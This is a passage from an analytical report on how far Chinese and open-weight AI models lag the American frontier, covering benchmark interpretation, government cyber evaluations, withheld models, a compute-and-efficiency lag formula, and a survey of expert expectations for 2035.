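On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task should be about 14 times as high. How much of that advantage shows up in a percentage score depends on how hard the test is:

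| Score of the weaker model | Its odds of success | Odds multiplied by 14 | Expected score of the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 32 to 1 | 457 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 44% | 0.79 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 92% |

The same advantage produces a gap of 3 percentage points on the easy test and 48 on the hard one. A benchmark is called saturated when the best models score nearly 100 per cent on it, and their scores can then be close even if their capabilities differ widely. One of CAISI's mathematics tests, OTIS-AIME 2025, has 30 questions, so a gap of 3 percentage points is less than one question.

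The actual scores show the same pattern. The table also includes GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model with about the same overall capability as DeepSeek V4.

| Test | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 87% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 73% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 41% | 78% |
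| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | – | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 32% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 appears close to the frontier in the first three rows, but GPT-5.5 leads by 33 to 39 percentage points in the last three.

On saturated tests, even the ranking of models can be misleading. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent on a set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, while Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Without it, scores on the mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower, a bigger difference than the one between the two models.

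The measured gap also depends on which fields are tested. In May, ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, so it carried a fifth of the weight, but the July results do not include it. The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored within about 2 percentage points of each other on the seven tests outside cybersecurity that CAISI gave both. Yet CAISI matched DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, released that December. GLM-5.2 did better on cyber tasks, with 39 per cent on CTF-Archive-Diamond against an estimated 32 per cent for DeepSeek V4, but the change of tests may account for some of the four-month difference.

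### Public tests and private tests

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 looks about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time, but in CAISI's results it looks similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the difference. CAISI had also committed to its tests beforehand, whereas a developer can choose which results to publish.

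Developers may also train their models for public tests, for instance on very similar problems. Two of CAISI's tests guard against this because their tasks are not public: PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used. DeepSeek V4 did badly on both.

DeepSeek V4 scores 74 per cent on the public software test SWE-Bench Verified but 44 per cent on the private PortBench. A simpler explanation than training towards the public test is that PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones. GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same scores as DeepSeek V4 on both tests, so if training explained the fall, OpenAI would have to have trained its model towards the public test to the same degree. The widest gap in the table is also on a public test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, though DeepSeek did not report a result for it. These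 figures are therefore good evidence that developers publish flattering selections of tests, but weaker evidence that they train towards public tests.

Artificial Analysis made its index more private and harder in October. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60 per cent of the weight in version 5, up from 45 per cent in version 4.3. Some of the new tests are also demanding, such as FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the maintainer of a software project would accept a model's change to the code. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the best closed and open-weight models had widened from 3 points to 12. Part of that change could be due to the new tests.

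Keeping the same tests for years would cause a different problem, because a test that was hard enough for the models of 2023 would show hardly any difference between those of 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark suits a particular era of AI, so no single set of benchmarks can measure the gap between open and closed models over its whole history.

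### Lags on cyber tasks

UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag combines results from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. Both models again did about as well as the same Claude models on a set of 96 tasks with a budget 20 times as large.

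The second kind of test is a simulated company network that a model has to break into on its own. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier even at release. On this test, DeepSeek V4 therefore lagged by more than seven months, and the published range fits GLM-5.2 better. UK AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

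In tests of models from January to September 2025, UK AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But the newer figures measure the lag behind models from November 2025 and February 2026, so they do not show how long open-weight developers will take to match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) presented the result as a shrinking gap, which is accurate for the models tested.

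A later estimate is at the upper end of the range. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index made up of cyber tests and found that GLM-5.3 matched the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. This version covers only cyber, although Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described the result as a gap "in intelligence". The gap on cyber can differ from the overall gap. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall.

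### Percentages are not months

Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent is the gap between two scores on LiveBench, a set of tests marked out of 100. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The same scores also mean that DeepSeek's model lost 14 per cent more marks, 18.9 instead of 16.6. Neither percentage measures how many months DeepSeek is behind, because that also depends on how fast the top LiveBench score is rising. If the top score were rising by 1 point a month, the 2.3-point gap would correspond to a little over two months, but if it were rising by only a quarter of a point a month because the test was nearly saturated, the gap would correspond to about nine months.

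Mint reported that the gap fell from 15 per cent earlier in the year to 9 per cent in May. Chinese developers may well have been catching up, but a gap measured this way also shrinks when both sides approach the maximum score.

The 2.7 per cent gap on Arena is even harder to interpret, because a rating scale has no natural zero. The gap is a lead of 39 points on a rating of about 1,450. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the lead would fall to 1.6 per cent, but the stronger model would still win 56 per cent of the votes.

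### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days people drew opposite conclusions from its results. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as writing that it had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag.

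They had several results to point to. Kimi K3 was ahead of every American model in Arena's votes on front-end coding, and it came third on Artificial Analysis's index. Moonshot also published results on 35 benchmarks:

| American model | Released before Kimi K3 | Benchmarks on which Kimi K3 did better |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 days | 30 of 35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 days | 12 of 35 |
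| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 days | 19 of 35 |

By this count Kimi K3 was roughly level with a model that was a week old.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) looked at what the 35 benchmarks tested. Twelve were for vision, twelve for agents, eight for coding, and three for reasoning and knowledge. None tested cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or work with very long documents, and there was little advanced mathematics. The results support the claim that Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in coding, but winning most benchmarks on such a list doesn't make it the better model overall.

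scaling01 then calculated the lag in the same way on two indexes. On each, he found the American models just above and just below Kimi K3 and counted the time since their release. He also fitted trend lines to the two countries' best models, which makes the result less dependent on a single release.

| Index | Lag from neighbouring models | Lag from trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
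| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Both rows use the same model and method, so the choice of index alone accounts for a difference of more than three months. scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's index because the other index put 58 per cent of its weight on agent tasks and short coding problems, which he thinks measure everyday usefulness. Epoch AI had not yet scored Kimi K3, so he estimated its score at 155.5 points from early results. Epoch AI later scored it at 157.3, which falls between the same two American models, so the lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months still holds.

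In the early results, Kimi K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A week after the announcement, the two government institutes tested a skill missing from Moonshot's list. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They gained full control of the software, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

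In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI did not give a lag in months. They called the results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability is based only on ExploitBench.

Fedasiuk's reading is right for the kinds of coding in which Kimi K3 matched the newest American models. For general capability, a lag of four to six months is better supported, because that estimate covers fields that Moonshot left out. scaling01 thinks the lag is even longer, partly because Kimi K3 needs more computation than its American rivals to reach an answer.

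Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By mid-October it was 14th on Arena's front-end list. In late November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. Mozilla estimated in September that the lag was three to six months, and Tom's Hardware suggests it could grow to nine. That assumes American developers stop Chinese ones from learning from their models' outputs, and the article doesn't explain the nine-month figure.

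### Models that developers hold back

All these comparisons depend on which models evaluators can test, and the leading developers don't release everything they have. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 for a restricted group of users, as part of its Project Glasswing. OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also offers a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers only. In testing, that model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, PYMNTS reports. OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

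An unreleased model widens the true gap in points at once, but not necessarily the lag in months. Kimi K3 had reached only the level of GPT-5.3 Codex, so its lag depends on when OpenAI first had a model that good, and the far stronger Mythos Preview makes no difference. In general,

true lag = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time between a developer first having a model at that level and releasing one.

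Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch, according to its documentation. This is the best evidence of how long the leader holds a model before releasing it. If OpenAI had also held GPT-5.3 Codex for six weeks and Moonshot had released Kimi K3 immediately, Kimi K3's lag would rise from 5.3 months to 6.7. If Moonshot had also waited six weeks, the lag would stay at 5.3 months.

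The six-week figure is one observation from one company, and scaling01 notes that the version employees used in February may have differed from the one Anthropic launched. He also suggests that American developers' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the lag, but offers no data. In July he presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. If he was right, the delay was at least seven weeks, since both models were public by early September.

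The delay also depends on whether it is measured for a company or a country. Anthropic's employees got access to Mythos Preview three and a half months before the company released Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about as capable, on 9 June. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and it scored within about a point of his estimate for Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. The public therefore had an American model of roughly that level after two months.

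Much less is known about the followers' delays. Alibaba showed a preview of Qwen3.8-Max in July, and Epoch AI dates its release to 2 August. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights up to 11 days after announcing the model, and it had not published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when Artificial Analysis ranked that model in October. These dates show when outsiders got access, but Chinese developers could have been using the models internally for weeks or months before then.

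The government institutes can partly avoid the problem because developers give them access to restricted models. For its July report, CAISI tested Mythos Preview with the safeguards around it switched off. The table compares it with GPT-5.5, which was already public, and GLM-5.2.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | 71% | 66% |
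| PortBench | 42% | 78% | 80% |

Including the restricted model in the comparison widens GLM-5.2's gap from 19 to 36 percentage points on ExploitBench, but by only 2 points on PortBench. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, the public model was ahead of the restricted one.

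## Predicting the lag from compute and efficiency

Projecting China's average lag of about seven months forward to 2030 assumes that its causes will stay the same. An alternative is to calculate the lag from those causes: how much more compute the leader has, and how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from how much performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute. A developer that invests i dollars gets performance

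p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. f_h improves as chips get cheaper for their speed, and f_a improves as algorithmic efficiency rises, meaning that the same performance takes fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

When costs fall, more actors can afford to train a model of a given performance (the access effect), and every actor, including the richest, gets more performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

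Suppose a capability would cost $2 billion to train today, and the cost falls fourfold a year. A developer with a budget of $1 billion can afford it within one year, one with $100 million within three, and one with $1 million within six. But after three years, the richest developer can use its $1 billion to train a model that would cost $64 billion today, so it has a much better model even though the original capability has spread.

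An exception arises when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and everyone else could catch up.

The basic model assumes that each actor's spending is constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. The first is the least realistic, since the largest developers have increased their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. When the leader's budget grows faster than everyone else's, its lead in performance grows too.

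### A formula for the lag

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, turns these effects into months. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, both use equally good methods, and the effective compute of both grows by a factor of g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold, so

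lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

If the leader has ten times as much compute, and each year compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, then g is 15 and the lag is 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, g is 30 and the lag is about eight months.

For a follower in the same relative position, faster progress means a shorter lag because the follower covers the distance sooner. If compute grew only twofold a year while efficiency still grew threefold, the lag from the same tenfold advantage would lengthen to 15 months.

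R should be the ratio between the two developers' largest training runs. This equals the ratio between their chip stocks only if both developers put the same share of their compute into the largest run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs, and another of similar proportions at Chinese companies. These estimates support the assumption of equal shares on average. But a follower could concentrate its compute. If it put 30 per cent into one run while the leader put in 10 per cent, a tenfold disadvantage in chips would become a 3.3-fold disadvantage in the largest run, and the lag would fall from 10 months to about five.

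The formula also works when R is changing, if one uses the ratio on a given day and the leader's growth rate. It then gives how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. With g at 15, each doubling of R adds 3.1 months to the lag. If the leader's compute grew fivefold a year and the follower's 2.5-fold, R would double each year, and a lag of 10 months would become 13 after one year, 16 after two and 19 after three.

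The lag is forecast to grow less for China. If the compute available to China grows 1.9-fold in 2027 and the leader's grows 2.6-fold, in line with the world's stock, R rises by a factor of 1.4 and the lag grows by a little over a month. If the new US rule stopped all growth in rented compute, the lag would grow by about two months.

### How fast efficiency improves

Efficiency is the hardest input to measure, because one has to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with the equation

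C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute and b the quality of its methods. Within a family of models trained in the same way, b is constant, so comparing the small and large versions gives k. The paper uses three generations of Meta's Llama models and gets an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b then rises by 0.297 a year, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

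That estimate depends heavily on 12 Llama models. The first two generations imply improvements of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, and the paper has no explanation for the difference. The full range is 1 to 50. An estimate based instead on the models with the best methods for their date, whether or not they are the most capable, is ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

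The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, its researcher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach that score and measured how fast this minimum fell. The median across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The researcher's overall estimate, which also takes account of earlier work, is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

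The results for individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest comes from a series that begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band with far less training compute. The difference arose because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its score, not because methods had improved that much in a week. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so outliers explain only part of the result.

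A comparison of two Alibaba models also suggests a high rate of efficiency improvement. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to an improvement of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model that writes many more words per answer, so it offsets some of the training savings by using more compute each time someone runs it.

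Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, including one by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, all between three- and fourfold a year. Anson Ho, who worked on several of the main studies, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and guesses about tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

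The next table shows the lag in months for different rates of improvement, with compute growing fivefold a year.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Leader has 5 times the compute | 10 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the Epoch AI and MIRI intervals | 8.4 | 12.0 | 20.4 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate for pre-training | 7.1 | 10.2 | 17.3 |
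| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 5.7 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| 10-fold | Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 4.9 | 7.1 | 12.0 |
| 20-fold | MIRI, overall estimate | 4.2 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 3.4 | 4.8 | 8.2 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a thirtyfold disagreement about efficiency changes the lag by a factor of only 2.5. For most purposes, then, the lag is less uncertain than the efficiency estimates used to calculate it.

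The observed lags fit the formula, but with more than one combination of compute ratio and efficiency. The United States has about seven times China's compute in the customs data and 14 times in the ownership data. A sevenfold ratio with sixfold efficiency and a 14-fold ratio with 20-fold efficiency both give a lag of 6.9 months, which matches the observed average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute was about a fiftieth of the largest known run, and the model was 10.7 months behind the leader at release, which is closest to the 20-fold row. However, its compute estimate is very rough, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how much compute the leader's model took.

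Dividing the number of index points that the leader's extra compute is worth by the number the frontier gains in a year also gives the lag, without an estimate of efficiency. The k estimated from the Llama models is equivalent to roughly 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every tenfold increase in compute. If the frontier gains 14 points a year, a tenfold compute advantage is worth about eight months. Cunningham and colleagues use a steeper slope, equivalent to 15 points, which gives 13 months. Their slope comes from comparing many different models, and it would be too steep if the models with more compute also had better methods.

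### Catching up and moving ahead

The studies disagree partly because some measure how much improvements in methods help the leader reach new capability levels, while others measure how fast the compute needed to reach an old level falls. MIRI measures the second, which it calls catch-up progress. This is the right input for predicting a lag, since the follower is by definition aiming for a level the leader has already reached.

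A follower can catch up faster because it knows that the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader did it, and can use the leader's model to produce training data. A catch-up rate therefore already includes the benefits of imitation, and subtracting more months for distillation would count that benefit twice.

The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, over an older design grew with scale. According to Epoch AI, the advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If newer methods behave similarly, a follower with less compute gains less from a method than the leader does, even when the leader publishes every detail. Cunningham and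 colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better method brings no gain until a developer has enough compute. It is uncertain how strong the effect is at frontier scale, because the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10^18 FLOP, many millions of times less than a frontier training run.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, could shorten the lag the most. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of Google's BERT model and took 3 per cent of the compute. If distillation cut the compute needed by even a factor of ten, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have enough on the day the leader's model came out. Its lag would be the time it needed to collect the outputs and train on them.

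That remaining time also limits what distillation can do. A follower can't copy a model it has no access to, and Epoch AI points out that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but doesn't make higher ones reachable. It can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it. If the leader withholds a model for a few months, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group, followers have to wait that much longer to start copying it.

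The evidence that distillation matters for frontier models is mostly indirect. Ho thinks it may help explain how DeepSeek got close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less compute, but he also says distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese models catch up. Some evidence points against a large effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its main efficiency estimate, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* notes that putting them back makes little difference. But developers rarely say whether they distilled a model, so some of the remaining models may have been distilled too.

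### Secrecy and the movement of staff

Under the formula, the follower has every new method as soon as the leader does. In practice, the follower learns of methods through publications, leaks, or employees who change jobs, or discovers them independently. Pilz and colleagues reported in 2023 that publication was dwindling. OpenAI had described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this information about GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues thought advances were by then spreading mainly through employees changing jobs.

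In the first example, with a tenfold compute advantage and efficiency growing threefold a year, methods that reach the follower six months late add 2.4 months to the lag. The extreme case is a follower that learns nothing from others and whose own research runs as far behind the leader's as its compute does. Efficiency then drops out of the formula, which becomes ln(R) divided by the log of compute growth alone:

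ln(10) / ln(5) = 1.43 years, or 17 months

Complete secrecy would therefore lengthen the lag from 10 months to 17. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, secrecy would lengthen it more, from 8 months to 17, because the follower would miss out on more progress.

The leading developers have disclosed even less since 2023, yet China's average lag in 2026 was close to its earlier average. Methods may still spread quickly by other routes, such as open weights or, potentially, the theft of a closed model's weights. Otherwise, something else, such as distillation, made up for the reduced disclosure.

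### Costs that don't fall with better methods

The access effect applies to the compute for a training run, but a developer also pays for researchers, experiments and data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning.

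Such costs can stop a capability from spreading. Suppose that reaching a certain level costs $1 billion for compute and $200 million for data and staff. If efficiency improves threefold a year and chips get 1.3 times as cost-effective, the compute bill falls to about $256 million after one year and $66 million after two. The total falls from $1.2 billion to $456 million and then $266 million, but it can never fall below the $200 million for data and staff. A developer with $150 million could therefore never reach that level, even though the formula for the lag would give a finite wait.

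Fixed costs may also fall, since a latecomer can buy existing data or generate it with someone else's model. Thinking Machines' first two scored models came within 12 months of the leader in July 2026, so these costs don't yet shut out every newcomer. They are a bigger obstacle for universities and small companies than for well-funded laboratories.

### AI systems that speed up their owner's research

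The leader's models could also help it find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from efficiency

The first number compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both are assumed to triple each year, so it equals 1. The third is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The feedback is then self-sustaining if one extra point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

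They estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but getting stronger. The true figure is probably lower than 9 per cent, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because research also depends on compute for experiments, which faster programming doesn't increase.

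The threshold is less certain than the comparison of 9 with 15 suggests. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, and the feedback would already be self-sustaining. With the flatter slope from the Llama models and efficiency improving threefold a year, the threshold rises to about 25 per cent. METR (2026), the research organisation where two of the authors work, calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ho thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than he used to, because much of the measured gain in efficiency may have come from larger training runs rather than research.

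Feedback can affect the lag long before it becomes self-sustaining. Suppose the leader's models raise its efficiency growth to sixfold a year while the follower's stays at threefold. The gap in effective compute then doubles every year, which adds about 2.4 months to the lag each year. How long this lasts depends on which models the follower can use for its own research. At 9 per cent more research output per point, a follower limited to its own models, which are 8 points behind, gets half as much research done as the leader with the same staff. If it can rent the leader's models six weeks after the leader's own employees get them, the models it uses are less than 2 points behind, and the leader gets only about 15 per cent more research done.

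A follower without that access will still eventually have models as good as the leader's are now. If it then gets the same boost from them, it will accelerate as the leader did, so the lag in months stays the same while the gap in points widens. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small technical lead could give one company or government vastly superior capabilities in this way.

The lag would grow if the leader turned its better models into revenue and the revenue into a larger share of the world's chips, or if it stopped sharing the methods its models discovered. The main evidence that feedback from better models to better research will stay limited is that research also needs compute for experiments and large training runs, which AI systems can't produce just by reasoning better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a limit from the time each cycle of model improvement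 takes. Capability can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the cycle time shrinks rapidly towards zero, although growth can still be faster than exponential.

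## What forecasters and experts expect

The lag formula and the compute projections depend on assumptions about future investment and policy. Forecasters can make their own judgements about these assumptions, such as whether export controls will last. But hardly anyone has asked them how many organisations will be able to build the best AI systems. There appears to be no large scored forecast, meaning one whose answers are later checked against the outcome, of the number of frontier-capable developers or countries in 2030. The closest substitutes are a survey about 2035, some small questions on forecasting websites, and predictions about when China will match particular American models.

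### A slider from two actors to dozens

Brandt and Segal collected 362 responses to *AI and the Next Global Order*, their survey for the Council on Foreign Relations, between 30 April and 16 June 2026. They asked, "By 2035, how concentrated or diffused do you expect frontier AI capabilities to be?" Respondents answered on a slider from 0 to 100. One end was labeled as two to three actors capable of building frontier systems, and the other as dozens of actors that could develop them independently.

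On the slider, 46 per cent of respondents chose the concentrated half and 54 per cent chose the diffuse half. Only 10 per cent gave a score between 40 and 60, and the rest clustered towards one end or the other.

The answers don't support Brandt and Segal's description of the first group as expecting two to three actors and the second as expecting dozens, because those numbers apply only to the ends of the slider. A respondent at 5 and a respondent at 45 both count towards the 46 per cent. The questionnaire also doesn't give the number of actors that a score of 50 stands for. The table shows two reasonable ways to read the scale, with 3 actors at one end and 36 at the other.

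| Number of actors a respondent expects | Score if equal distances mean equal differences | Score if equal distances mean equal ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 21 |
| 12 | 27 | 56 |
| 20 | 52 | 76 |

Someone who expects 12 actors is on the concentrated half under the first reading and on the diffuse half under the second.

Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as an actor. In September 2026, ten developers in two countries were within 12 months of the leader. A respondent who expected that to stay the same could answer close to 0 by counting countries, or close to the middle by counting developers. Brandt and Segal suggest the two clusters could reflect different ideas of what diffusion means, or disagreement about whether more compute will keep producing better models.

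Later in the same survey, respondents chose which frontier landscape was most likely in 2035. The options included a US–China duopoly far ahead of everyone else, the same duopoly with several near-peer states, and five or more actors at or near the frontier. Answers to this question are easier to interpret than a slider position, but Brandt and Segal don't discuss them.

### Older and younger respondents

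Older respondents were much less likely to expect concentration.

| Age | Respondents | Share expecting concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 35–49 | 65 | 61% |
| 50–64 | 64 | 53% |
| 65 and over | 95 | 32% |

The overall majority expecting diffusion depends on the oldest group. Among the 129 respondents aged 35 to 64, about 57 per cent expected concentration. The 29-percentage-point difference between the youngest and oldest groups in the table is too large for small group sizes alone to explain. Brandt and Segal don't offer a reason for it.

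The sample therefore matters a great deal. CFR sent the survey to its own members and to a network of foreign-policy institutes, and Brandt and Segal don't claim that the respondents represent a wider population. Of those who gave their details, 84 per cent were based in North America, 41 per cent were at least 65 and only 1 per cent were under 35. About 17 per cent worked mainly in AI or computer science research. While 73 per cent rated their knowledge of international relations as 4 or 5 out of 5, only 39 per cent rated their knowledge of technical developments in AI that highly.

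### Events that could change the answer

The survey also listed seven events and asked how each would shift respondents' estimates if it happened within three years.

| Event | Most common view of its effect on frontier capability |
|---|---|
| Nationalisation of a leading AI laboratory | Concentrates it (over 60%) |
| Serious AI accident | Concentrates it (over 60%) |
| US–China conflict | Concentrates it (53%) |
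| Binding international treaty | Concentrates it (43%) |
| Open-source release that matches the frontier | Spreads it (over 65%) |
| Shared compute and frontier training by a coalition in the Global South | Spreads it (over 65%) |
| Large protests against AI | Little effect (54%) |

The answer about open-source releases suggests that many respondents were thinking about who could access frontier systems, although the slider measured views on who could build them. The answer about the coalition is nearly true by definition, because CFR described the coalition as already training frontier-class models independently of the United States and China.

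These answers are conditional, so they affect a forecast only in proportion to how likely the events are. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts and scores them once the outcome is known, provides a rough estimate for treaties. Its page *AI labs collaborate at least a little on safety in 2030* lists a related question on which 110 forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance of a US–China treaty to limit artificial general intelligence before 2030. Forecasts of nationalisation are scarce. Metaculus' question on whether any of a list of AI companies will be nationalised before 2030 had only three forecasters in June 2026.

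### Six frontier laboratories at the end of 2025

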